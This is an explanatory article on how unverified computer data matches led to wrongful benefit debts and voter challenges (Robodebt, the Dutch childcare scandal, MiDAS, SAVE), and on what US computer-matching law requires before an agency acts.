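# Independent verification before automated adverse decisions in public administration

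## How a data match becomes a decision against a person

A computer match is an automated comparison of records from two sources to find people whose records disagree or overlap. Agencies that pay benefits routinely run such matches, for example comparing the earnings that claimants reported with those that employers reported to the tax office, to find people who may have been overpaid or may have no right to the benefit at all. Some agencies have then taken an adverse action (a decision that harms the person, such as stopping a benefit, raising a debt or imposing a penalty) without first checking whether the match was right. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the MiDAS system in the US state of Michigan are among the best-documented administrative failures in this field.

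### From the match to the debt

Ruth, an invented claimant, works in a warehouse from January to June for $2,000 a fortnight (two weeks). She then loses the job, and from July to December she draws an unemployment benefit of $600 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. Claimants can earn $200 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and the agency deducts 50 cents for each dollar above that. After the year ends, her former employer reports her pay to the tax office as a single figure, $26,000.

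Before a program can compare two files, it has to link them to one person. *Data matching*, a chapter from an Australian Senate committee's inquiry into Robodebt, describes how the benefits agency, Centrelink, gives claimants' identity details to the tax office, which returns income data only where it has high confidence that both files belong to the same person. Ruth's files link correctly. The program finds $26,000 in one file and nothing in the other, so it lists her as a raw hit, which is a name that a computer match has produced and nobody has checked yet.

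Data matches tend to flag more cases than an agency's staff can investigate. Centrelink's income match flagged roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government. Staff investigated about 20,000 of them, the ones they rated riskiest. Checking the rest by hand would have cost too much, and in 2015 the department proposed an online system that would let it work through all of them.

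Independent verification means checking the disputed fact against evidence other than the match itself before acting on it. For Ruth, one letter to the warehouse would be enough. The payroll would show thirteen fortnights of wages ending in June, and the case would close. Centrelink's staff used to do much the same. They asked the claimant for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. The Parliament of Australia committee reported that in 2009–10 about 25.5 percent of discrepancies ended with the claimant or the employer showing that the payments had been correct. If staff were already selecting the riskiest cases, the share of correct payments among all raw matches was probably higher.

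Suppose nobody writes to the warehouse, and Ruth just gets a letter asking her to confirm or correct an annual income of $26,000. The figure is right, so she confirms it. Under Australia's 2016 system, if a claimant confirmed the annual total without adding fortnightly details, the department calculated from the tax figure alone. Glenn found that many people who complained to the Ombudsman had not realized this. Proper notice means telling the person what the agency found, on what evidence, and how and by when to dispute it. Ruth's letter is inadequate because she cannot tell from it what her answer will lead to.

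The agency now applies income averaging, which divides income for a long period evenly over shorter ones, whether or not the person earned it evenly. It spreads Ruth's $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 in each, including the thirteen in which she had no work. That is $800 over the limit, so the agency concludes that it overpaid her by $400 in each of those thirteen fortnights and that she owes $5,200. In fact she owes nothing. She is a false positive, a person wrongly flagged as ineligible, overpaid or fraudulent.

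To escape the debt, Ruth has to find her old payslips. The burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence, has moved from the agency to her. An agency can compel an employer to hand over its payroll, but Ruth can only ask, and the warehouse may have closed by then. If she finds nothing, or if the letter went to an old address, the agency makes a default finding, which is a decision against a person because no answer, or no accepted answer, arrived in time. Glenn noted that when the Australian department tried out its new letters in 2015, only 40 percent of recipients got in touch. Some people stay silent because they have something to hide, but others have moved or did not understand the letter, and the agency cannot tell which.

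Ruth's debt may be an automated decision, meaning that a computer system determines its content without a person judging the individual case, or an official may sign it off. The signature protects her only if it follows meaningful human review, which is review by a person with the information, time and authority to change the result. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Self Employed Australia's collection of extracts from the report of the public inquiry into Robodebt, includes an allegation by a Centrelink employee who went to a journalist in early 2017. The employee alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that claimants or employers had already sent in. An officer under that restriction could correct very few cases, even after looking at every one.

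The agency then collects the debt. In Australia it could withhold up to 15 percent of a claimant's current payments, take tax refunds, draw on bank accounts or pass the debt to a private collector. Ruth can appeal, but the agency may collect before the appeal is decided. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms C asked for a reassessment of a debt of A$4,386 in November 2016. One of her former employers had gone out of business and another had archived its documents. In December a debt collection agency demanded the full sum at once. In January the department recalculated the debt by hand and got A$508.

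### What a discrepancy proves

Ruth's trouble came from using the wrong period, an easy mistake to make with income records. Australian employers had to give the tax office only an annual total, and about half of the records the tax office passed on in 2016 included part-year employment. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter. The state later found that some claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks when they drew benefits, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

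Two records can also disagree for other reasons when nobody has been overpaid. A program may join the files of two people who share a name and a date of birth. It may count one job twice because the employer appears under two names; the Centrelink employee of 2017 listed doubled income among the main causes of wrong debts. A record may have been correct when it was entered but out of date by the day of the match. Or the two offices may define income differently, so that the tax figure includes money that the benefit rules ignore, a fault the same employee also listed. A discrepancy is a good reason to ask a question. The public inquiry, formally a Royal Commission, observed that Robodebt's planners seemed to have reasoned from hundreds of thousands of discrepancies in past years to debts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars still to be recovered, although a discrepancy does not necessarily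 mean that anyone was overpaid.

An overpayment does not establish fraud either, because fraud requires intent. If Ruth had worked one day in August and forgotten to report it, the agency would have overpaid her slightly and could ask for the money back. To punish her, it would need evidence of what she knew and intended, which a comparison of two sums of money does not provide. The Royal Commission made a related criticism of the 10 percent penalty that Centrelink added to many debts. It held that the penalty required compelling evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and that officials seemed to have assumed this failure because a debt existed.

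The distinction also affects how to interpret these systems' error rates. When Michigan's agency reviewed its fraud findings and reversed a large share of them, it said that in most of the reversed cases the claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Those people were false positives for fraud and, if the agency was right about the money, true positives for overpayment. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), the 2024 report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concluded that flawed legislation had erased the difference between deliberate misuse and mistakes, so that people who made a small mistake became "fraudsters".

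### Three failures

Robodebt is the popular name for what Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, calls the Income Compliance Program. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government averaged people's annual income and demanded repayment of benefits they had supposedly received in error. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the final settlement, Beach (2026) wrote that the government raised unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The class action was larger, with about 648,000 members, but according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), about 202,000 of them had debts that the government had assessed from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. The 125,000 people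 counted in Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* are those who registered for a share of the A$475 million in compensation.

The Dutch tax office, which also administers childcare benefit, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over more than a decade, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The broadcaster RTL brought the affair to light in 2018. The office stopped parents' benefits, in some cases without assessing them individually, and demanded money back. The firmest figures come from the compensation scheme, to which 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025. The government had recognized 43,753 parents as wronged by then, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on the scheme, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The second figure is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least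 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The responsible minister rejected this claim in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that the old mailing records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied.

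MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, identified supposed unemployment insurance fraud and assessed penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state cut off benefits, garnished wages and seized tax refunds, and that some of the accused lost their homes. The agency's completed review covered 49,910 people it had accused of fraud. The more familiar figure of about 40,000 comes from an interim statement three months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and refers to the people involved in the roughly 50,000 cases then under review. In the completed review, the agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases that MiDAS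 had originally resolved by itself. A 93 percent error rate, also widely cited, comes from an earlier check of 22,427 cases described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

Most of these systems followed fixed rules that people had written in advance, such as comparing two totals, dividing by the number of fortnights, or treating a missed deadline as an answer. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past cases, played a small part, though the Dutch tax office did use a machine-learning model to score risk and select files for its officials. The difference affects how errors arise and how hard they are to explain, but it matters much less to someone in Ruth's position, who faces a claim about herself that somebody may or may not have checked. With either kind of system, the question is what must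 happen after the computer produces its output and before it leads to harm.

The US Congress partly addressed this problem in 1988 by passing the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. For matches the act covers, an agency must generally verify the results independently, and give the person notice and time to contest them, before taking adverse action.

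## What US computer-matching law requires before an agency acts

The first well-known federal match took place in 1977, eleven years before Congress passed the act. Joseph Califano, who headed the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, announced Project Match, which compared the federal payroll with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program for poor families. He wanted to find government employees who were drawing welfare illegally. A name on both lists did not prove that someone was doing so, since a parent in a low-paid or part-time federal job could lawfully receive some welfare.

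In *Project Match*, a memo to federal personnel directors, Jacobson (1977) reported that a first run in the District of Columbia had produced more than 1,700 "raw matches". Jacobson expected many of the matched employees to be entitled to their benefits, and told the directors that staff had to review every name before anyone revealed or acted on it. Each employing agency would supply job details, and the local welfare office would then decide whether the person was eligible.

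An earlier pilot among the 6,000 Washington employees of Califano's own department produced 216 raw hits, Time magazine reported. Of these people, 77 were not entitled to welfare and 39 were receiving too much, while the other 100, or 46 percent, were in neither group. The national match produced about 33,000 raw hits, according to Clarke's (1994) study of matching in the United States and Australia. Officials cut the list to 7,100, investigated 638 cases internally and prosecuted 55 people. About 35 convictions followed, all for minor offenses, with no prison sentences and less than $10,000 in fines.

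These numbers don't give an error rate. Some people presumably left the list because they were entitled to their welfare, and others because nobody reviewed their cases. The project generated more information than officials could follow up properly, according to *Computer Matching To Detect Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, a chapter of a 1986 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. The 35 convictions may also understate the number of people overpaid, because a conviction requires far more evidence than a finding of overpayment. Clarke thought the project was costly and achieved very little. The department's inspector general drew nearly the opposite conclusion and, in the HEW Office of Inspector General's *Annual Report* (1979), urged Congress to endorse regular matching of welfare rolls against payrolls and other files.

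Government lawyers had also argued over whether the department could run the match. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that nothing yet indicated that any particular employee had probably broken the law, so the commission had no good reason to hand over anyone's record. The commission released its tapes anyway. When personnel officials asked whether they should notify the employees, the Justice Department argued against it, saying Project Match was a law enforcement program.

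### What agencies found when they checked

In 1982, Massachusetts ran the best-known state match of the period, comparing its welfare rolls with bank records. It found about 600 recipients whose accounts seemed to exceed the program's limit and sent about 160 of them notices ending their benefits. OTA recounted that the information was wrong for more than 110 of those 160. Some files had an incorrect Social Security number, for instance, and some accounts held money in trust for burial expenses.

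The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the number of federal computer matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. It asked agencies what share of their hits proved accurate when staff checked them, and they reported figures from 0.1 to 100 percent.

| Whom the match looked for | Raw hits | Share that staff confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants in federally assisted housing with unreported income, five cities | Not given | 13–55% |
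| Commerce Department employees drawing unemployment benefits | 98 | About 10% |
| Federal employees and pensioners wrongly drawing veterans' compensation | 5,166 | About 23% |
| Current and former federal employees behind on student loans | 46,860 | 100% |

The Department of Education itself supplied the 100 percent figure for student loans. That figure may be right, since it is fairly easy to confirm that a borrower in default is also on a federal payroll, and much harder to establish that a tenant concealed income. The low figures may understate accuracy, because some unconfirmed hits may never have been fully checked. Still, if the Commerce Department had acted on all 98 of its hits, it might have been wrong about nine times in ten. For most of the matches in the survey, the agencies had no figure for the share of hits confirmed.

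Checking the hits was the most expensive part of a match. Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, suggested that in large matches officials need only analyze a sample of the hits and then proceed cautiously against any individual where there was doubt. A sample can show how well a match works in general, but not which of the unsampled hits are wrong. If 90 percent of the sampled hits are right, about 10 percent of the people outside the sample still face an adverse action they don't deserve.

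Some evidence suggested that agencies could afford to do better. OTA described a study in which David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf estimated that wage matching at welfare agencies in four places produced benefits of $1.19 to $2.67 for every dollar of cost, including the wages of the staff who followed up the hits. Greenberg and Wolf had chosen programs that worked well and had enough staff for the follow-up, so the result does not apply to matching in general. Few agencies could have said how their own programs compared. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, pointed out in 1986 that agencies had no formal duty to analyze the costs or benefits of a match.

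The Deficit Reduction Act of 1984 contained a narrower version of the 1988 rule. It required states to set up systems for checking the incomes of people on welfare, Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment benefits. An agency could not cut anyone's benefits until it had taken appropriate steps to verify the information independently. It also had to tell the person what it had found and allow a challenge. The 1988 act extended these protections to matches for federal benefit programs generally.

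### The conditions in the 1988 act

President Reagan signed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act on October 18, 1988. The Act regulates matches that other laws allow but gives agencies no new power to match records, as the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022) explains. It protects US citizens and permanent residents. It covers computerized comparisons that agencies use to decide eligibility for federal benefit programs or to recover money paid under them, and some comparisons of federal payroll records. Congress exempted several kinds of match, including some for tax administration and criminal investigation.

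Before a match, the agency that holds the records and the agency that wants them must sign a written agreement, which lasts at most 18 months unless they renew it. The agreement must set out the purpose of the match, the data they will compare, any savings they expect and what they know about the accuracy of the records. It must also include their procedures for verifying the results, so they have to decide how to check the names before they receive them.

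The central provision is 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), reprinted in the Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974*. An agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a person's benefit, or take any other adverse action, because of a match until it has independently verified the information. Congress defined independent verification as "investigation and confirmation of specific information relating to an individual". Where relevant, the agency has to confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it for his or her own use, and when the person had it.

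Agencies have made mistakes about each of these facts. In Massachusetts, a recipient's account held money in trust for a burial, which the recipient could not spend. In the earlier example of Ruth, the warehouse worker, the agency was wrong only about the period. Under the US rule, the agency would have had to confirm in which fortnights she earned her wages before it asked her to repay any benefits. Income averaging instead assumes, without checking, that she earned the same amount each fortnight.

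The duty to verify falls on whichever agency intends to act, including a state agency that has received federal records. Congress did not specify which official should do the work or how much evidence is enough. But it put the burden of proof on the agency, at least at this stage, by requiring the agency to investigate and confirm. On the wording of the law, then, a default finding should not count as verification, because a claimant who ignores a letter has not confirmed anything.

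The agency must also send the person a notice that states its findings and explains that he or she can contest them. The provision does not expressly require the agency to describe the evidence behind the findings, so an agency might comply with a letter that names an employer and a sum but leaves the claimant to guess where the sum came from.

After sending the notice, the agency has to wait for any response period set by the program's law or regulations. If none is set, the person has 30 days from the mailing of the notice. The agency can act sooner only if it determines that waiting may harm or significantly threaten public health or safety. This exception might apply if a match suggested that a doctor paid through a federal health program had lost a medical license, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a few hundred dollars in excess benefits.

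An agency that supplies records must stop doing so if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification or notice. A person harmed by a federal agency's violation of these rules can sue the agency. If the court finds that the agency acted intentionally or willfully, the person can recover actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000.

### The waiver of 1990

In 1990 Congress relaxed the act in two ways. The act had given everyone 30 days to respond, but the amendment let some benefit programs keep the shorter periods already in their rules. It also let an agency skip independent verification for certain kinds of data if its Data Integrity Board agreed.

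Every federal agency that takes part in a covered match must have a Data Integrity Board. Its members are senior agency officials, including the inspector general if the agency has one, though the inspector general may not chair it. The board approves matching agreements, reviews the agency's matches each year and reports on them to the Office of Management and Budget. At the Social Security Administration in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, the head of the privacy office chaired the board, and the other members included the deputy commissioners for operations, computer systems and budget. Several of the people who judged whether a match was sound therefore also ran the programs that used it. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that, in their early years, the boards had not canceled or refused any match as a result of the new review process.

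A board can waive verification only if it finds that the information is limited to people's identification and the amount of benefits that the agency supplying the data has paid them under a federal program. It must also have "a high degree of confidence" that the data are accurate. The exception is sensible because an agency's own records are about the best evidence of what it paid. If the Department of Veterans Affairs reports that it pays a man $500 a month, a clerk who called the department to check would be given a figure from the same records. Wages are different because the agency supplying the figure did not pay them and knows only what an employer reported.

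The waiver still has a weakness, because a board considers a source of data as a whole and nobody then has to check each person's case. A file that is 99 percent accurate might well justify a high degree of confidence, yet it would produce 500 errors in a match that affected 50,000 people. Only the notice would protect those 500 people. It is also unclear how accurate a file must be. The Office of Management and Budget published proposed guidance in 1991 and invited comments on what evidence should justify a high degree of confidence, but the Congressional Research Service found that it had still not issued a final version as of 2022.

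The House committee report on the amendment that loosened the rule contains the best statement of why the rule exists. The committee wrote that no one should lose a benefit merely because a match had turned that person up as a "raw hit". It wanted to prevent computers from affecting people's rights automatically, without human involvement or a reasonable effort to find out whether the information was accurate, complete and timely. It also rejected any general presumption that information is correct because it came from a computer.

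### How agencies apply the rule

The act's effect on daily work is easiest to see in staff instructions such as the Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), which the agency still publishes. These instructions cover Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes who are elderly, blind or disabled. Before taking any adverse action because of a match, staff must independently verify all the data it produced and give the recipient advance notice.

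According to the same page, the agency's board has approved the waiver for data from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Railroad Retirement Board and the Office of Personnel Management, all of which pay pensions or other benefits. When a match with their data turns up a payment that needs no further inquiry, the computer records it, generates the notice and adjusts the person's benefit, an automated decision that the act permits. The agency also treats matches against its own files, including its earnings records, as outside the verification rule.

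For other matches, staff first try to verify the information with the recipient. If the recipient doesn't reply, staff must follow a separate set of instructions before suspending payments. The match alone is therefore not enough to stop the benefit, but a recipient who doesn't reply may eventually lose it on the separate ground of failing to provide information. In practice, this brings back some of the risk of a default finding. The extent of that risk depends on whether staff contact the employer or the bank when they can't reach the recipient.

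State unemployment agencies have a similar duty when they use the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of newly hired employees and quarterly wages. In the matching agreement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the state acknowledges that the directory "is not conclusive evidence" of a person's address or employment, and that it must verify the information independently before it denies, reduces or ends benefits. The Congressional Research Service presents this as a program keeping the check despite the waiver. However, the wording of the 1990 amendment seems to require the check, because wages and hiring dates are not benefits paid by the supplying agency.

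### A wage match from March

Suppose another claimant, Daniel, has drawn $400 a week in unemployment benefits since February and has reported no work. On May 11 his state compares its claims with the directory and gets a raw hit on him. A catering firm has reported that it hired him on March 2 and paid him $1,800 between January and March. If the state assumed he had worked ever since March 2, it would stop his payments and ask him to repay ten weeks of benefits, or $4,000.

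The act does not yet allow the state agency to do so. An employee must first ask the firm for its payroll or find other evidence, such as payslips. The payroll confirms the amount, $1,800. The employee must then check that Daniel, not somebody using his Social Security number, received the money, perhaps by asking him and comparing his bank statement with the firm's record of deposits. Daniel agrees that he received the pay.

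The firm entered him in its system on March 2, but his first shift was on March 16, and he left on March 27. He earned $900 in each of those two weeks. If earnings of that size cancel a week's benefit in his state, the state overpaid him $800. But it has no reason to stop his payments in May, because the job ended six weeks before the match.

The state now sends Daniel a notice of these findings and explains that he can contest them. It waits for the period set by its unemployment rules, or 30 days if they set none, and deals with any objection he makes. It can then recover the $800, though it has still not established fraud.

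Suppose instead that the catering firm has closed and Daniel has kept no records. The state could look for other evidence, such as the firm's tax filings or its bank's records of the payments. If it found none, the act would not allow it to take the money back on the basis of an unverified database entry. Ruth would have owed the full debt in the same position.

### The missing measurements

Little is known about how many people this procedure has protected. Congress required the Data Integrity Boards to report each year on the matches their agencies took part in, the agreements they rejected and any violations discovered. The statute's list of items to report does not include the number of raw hits or how many of them staff rejected after checking. The Office of Management and Budget once had to combine the boards' reports into one for Congress, but Congress abolished that duty in the 1990s.

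The agencies' matching agreements are also little help in judging how often matches are wrong. They estimate savings or costs, but often not both. In one agreement that the Congressional Research Service examined, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the housing department estimated that comparing their disaster aid records would save $101.5 million and cost about $790,000. An agency could save that much with very few false positives or with a great many.

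The remaining figures are from before the act: the 46 percent of hits in the 1977 pilot that were in neither problem group, the Massachusetts termination notices, and the agencies' answers to OTA. They are good evidence that raw hits were often wrong at the time, but not of how often hits are wrong now, when agencies have better records and better ways of linking them, or of how thoroughly staff now investigate the hits they receive.

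## Matches that US law does not reach or does not control

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights*, the 1988 act's duty to verify applies only to a "matching program," meaning a match for federal benefits or federal personnel. If a state licensing board compared its list of nurses with federal immigration records and suspended everyone who seemed to have no right to work, the act would not require the board to verify any of the matches first. State law or the constitutional right to a hearing might still protect the nurses.

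### Exceptions and gaps

The act does not apply to some matches that serve a covered purpose, because Congress wrote exceptions into the definition. For instance, an agency can match records to seize a debtor's tax refund without following the act. For some of these refund programs, though, the exception applies only if their own rules on verification, notice and hearings are similar to the act's.

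The exception for law enforcement covers only agencies or units that mainly enforce criminal law, and only after they have begun investigating a named person. For example, detectives who suspect a particular man of collecting his dead mother's pension may match his records to gather evidence against him. Project Match, which the Justice Department called a law enforcement program in 1977, would not have qualified because it began with the whole federal payroll and no suspect.

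The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 gave a much broader exemption to inspectors general, who investigate fraud and waste in federal agencies. A comparison no longer counts as a matching program if an inspector general runs it for an audit or investigation, or if an agency runs it in coordination with an inspector general. If an inspector general compared disability pensioners with a state payroll and passed 5,000 unverified matches to the pension agency, the 1988 act would not stop the agency from immediately suspending all 5,000 pensions. The only limits would be the pension program's own rules and the Constitution.

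The Congressional Research Service notes that the act also does not apply to matches that involve private parties and their data. A benefits agency could therefore buy income records from a credit bureau and compare them with its rolls without being bound by the act, although there is no obvious reason to trust a commercial file more than a government one. Manual comparisons are also exempt, because the act's definition covers only computerized ones. This gap matters less, since clerks cannot compare millions of names by hand.

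Agencies can also decide that the act does not cover what they are doing. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) found that agencies interpreted the act's scope differently, partly because of unclear guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which is supposed to tell them how to apply it. The act refers to comparing systems of records, so an agency might conclude that it does not apply when a clerk looks up one claimant in another agency's database. Two agencies could then make the same check on the same kind of claimant, with only one of them following the act. For matches the act does cover, the budget office's unfinished guidance on waiving verification left agencies similar freedom.

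### What a wronged person can sue for

Even when the act applies, a person whom an agency has willfully wronged may recover very little. The Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that a person must prove some actual damages to receive even the $1,000 minimum, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that "actual damages" means financial loss.

Cooper was a pilot with HIV whose name came up when two federal agencies compared a list of 45,000 pilots with Social Security's disability rolls. He sued over the sharing of his medical information but could recover nothing because he claimed only emotional distress. The same rule would apply to a pensioner if a federal agency willfully stopped her payments without checking a match and later restored them in full. She could claim $1,000 if she had paid a $40 late fee on her rent as a result, but nothing if she had only spent a month in fear of eviction.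 If a state agency had stopped her payments, she could not sue it for damages under this law, because the provision covers only federal agencies.

Under the Privacy Act, which includes the 1988 act, a court can order a federal agency to correct a person's record but not to stop disclosing records unlawfully. In *Memorandum Opinion*, the federal district judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) held that people can obtain an order to stop unlawful disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agency decisions. The government disputes this. Her ruling concerned the largest recent expansion of federal matching, most of which the verification rule was not written to cover.

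### The expansion of SAVE

The Department of Homeland Security runs an online service called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, or SAVE. Congress required it in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005. But a user could search for only one person at a time and had to supply an immigration number. States often lacked that number, and most citizens born in the US do not have one.

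In March 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders that encouraged more matching. The first directed agencies to share unclassified records among themselves to the maximum extent consistent with law, which left the 1988 act's conditions in force. The second, on elections, directed Homeland Security to give states a free way to check voters' citizenship and the Social Security Administration to make its records available. On May 22 Homeland Security launched a version of SAVE that searched Social Security records and accepted lists of names.

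Elena, a hypothetical voter, got her Social Security number as a permanent resident in 2005 and became a citizen in 2015. She did not have to tell Social Security about the change until she needed a replacement card or claimed a benefit, so its file still lists her as a foreigner allowed to work. Her state uploads her name, date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number. The program finds her file and reads the old entry.

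If the state or Social Security has Elena's immigration number, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. If those do not show that she is a citizen, an analyst searches for her by hand, using paper records if necessary. This is a real second check because it uses evidence other than the first match. If neither the state nor Social Security has the number, the automated search ends, and SAVE prompts the state either to supply the number, which it probably can't do, or to ask Elena for proof.

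Under the department's standard agreement, states must contact the voter after any response other than "U.S. citizen". Elena therefore has to prove her citizenship, although the error is in a government file. The full search would not help everyone either. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that the government acknowledges SAVE cannot verify some groups of foreign-born citizens.

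Joffe-Block described the case of Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became an American as a teenager when his parents naturalized. Texas ran its voter list through SAVE, which flagged more than 2,700 possible noncitizens, and sent Nel a letter telling him to prove his citizenship. When he did not answer in time, the state removed him from the rolls by default. Officials reinstated him after he showed them a renewed passport.

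Nel was one of four flagged citizens in Texas who gave sworn statements in the lawsuit. Two of them sent proof within the 30 days allowed and stayed registered, while Nel and one other lost their registrations. The defendants did not dispute their accounts.

### How many citizens SAVE flagged

The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Nobody has established how many of those flagged are citizens, but there are two partial answers.

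An independent investigation found that 25 percent of the people flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute the figure in court. These voters had presumably shown their documents to a government office, so a search of existing files might have cleared them without a letter to them. The 25 percent is a minimum for the share of citizens on the list, since others on it may have been citizens who had never been asked for proof.

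The wider figure comes from a December 2026 study of the database by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. According to *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026), the study found that SAVE had flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked and that 22 percent of those flagged were citizens. The center thought the true share was probably higher. The study's flagging rate is less than half the rate implied by the government's totals, so the two may not cover the same states or the same stage of checking. If 22 percent held for all 28,635 names, about 6,300 would belong to citizens.

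SAVE can have an error rate this high among flagged voters and still be highly accurate overall. Nearly all registered voters are citizens, and SAVE confirmed most of them correctly. Because so few noncitizens are on the rolls, even a small number of outdated files can account for a large share of the flags. The center concluded that SAVE is useful for confirming citizenship and that officials should carefully check its noncitizen results against other information.

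Homeland Security warned in internal documents from July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in the Social Security records could produce incomplete or false results. Social Security described its citizenship data as accurate for its own programs but possibly out of date for other uses. Homeland Security nevertheless ran the system on the assumption that the data were accurate. The House committee had rejected a similar presumption when it amended the matching law in 1990.

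### The ruling of June 22, 2026

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. Judge Sooknanan ruled for them nine months later, finding that the government had broken three laws.

The Social Security Act forbids officials from disclosing Social Security numbers and related records obtained under laws passed since October 1990. Sooknanan held that the new system disclosed both and noted that the government had not argued otherwise in her court.

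The Privacy Act generally requires an agency to get a person's consent before disclosing their record. One exception, for "routine use", applies if the new purpose is compatible with the one for which the agency collected the information. Social Security had collected citizenship data to decide who could work and who could draw benefits, and Sooknanan found that checking voters was not a compatible purpose. The government also broke the act's rule that an agency must announce a new use at least 30 days ahead and invite comments. It published its notices in October and November 2025, more than five months after the launch.

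Third, she found that the change was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Among other things, the agencies had not considered people like Elena, who had left an old Social Security entry unchanged without knowing that the government would later use it to question their right to vote.

Sooknanan did not decide whether the government had violated the 1988 matching act, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. In the League of Women Voters' *First Amended and Supplemental Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs invoked the act only where agencies were using the new SAVE to decide eligibility for federal benefits. They complained that the government had not given public notice of a matching program or released information about it. The government replied in its *Reply to opposition to motion* (2026) that these claims had no merit.

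The ruling therefore does not support the idea that the benefits verification rule protects voters, and the definition of a matching program suggests that it does not. Whether benefit checks are matching programs is still unanswered. If they are, the verification duty applies to them. This question may affect more people than the one about voters. The complaint cites official figures from November 2025 showing 46 million voter queries and more than 110 million queries from federal agencies about federally funded benefits.

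Sooknanan wrote in a footnote that the government had evidently broken the Privacy Act's accuracy rules too. She did not base her decision on those violations either, because the law on remedies for inaccurate records is more complicated.

Sooknanan's *Order* (2026) vacated the two notices, one from each agency, and the modified SAVE system that the Homeland Security notice described. The older SAVE, which allowed single searches by immigration number, remained lawful.

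### The government's defense and the stay

The government switched off the new features, but on July 7 a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had earlier settled a lawsuit over the old system's limits. On September 4 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 not to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. The government then went to the Supreme Court.

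The government's lawyers argued that SAVE harms nobody. In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, Sauer (2026) wrote that the system "never definitively asserts that a person is not a U.S. citizen" and that states decide what to do with the answers. Texas had similarly told the lower court that it always verified a SAVE response further before canceling a registration. In the cases before the court, however, the further step was a letter demanding proof. A letter can clear a citizen who receives it and has the papers, but when nobody answers, the state cancels the registration without having learned anything new.

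The government's main legal argument relied on a 1996 immigration law that requires Homeland Security to answer state and local agencies that ask about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The law also bars officials from restricting the sharing of such information with the department, regardless of any other law. The government read this as overriding the limits in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. Sooknanan had rejected that reading because the law forbids officials to obstruct sharing but does not give them a new power to share.

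On September 25, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court suspended her ruling, with three justices dissenting. The majority accepted that the plaintiffs probably had a right to sue, since having to prove one's citizenship is itself an injury, but thought their claims would probably fail. It reasoned that if the 1996 law did not override the others, officials would have to break one law or another whenever someone asked for these records. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson answered in dissent that when a statute forbids disclosure, the restriction comes from the statute itself, and the 1996 law binds only agencies and people. She also criticized the majority for ignoring the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalized citizens.

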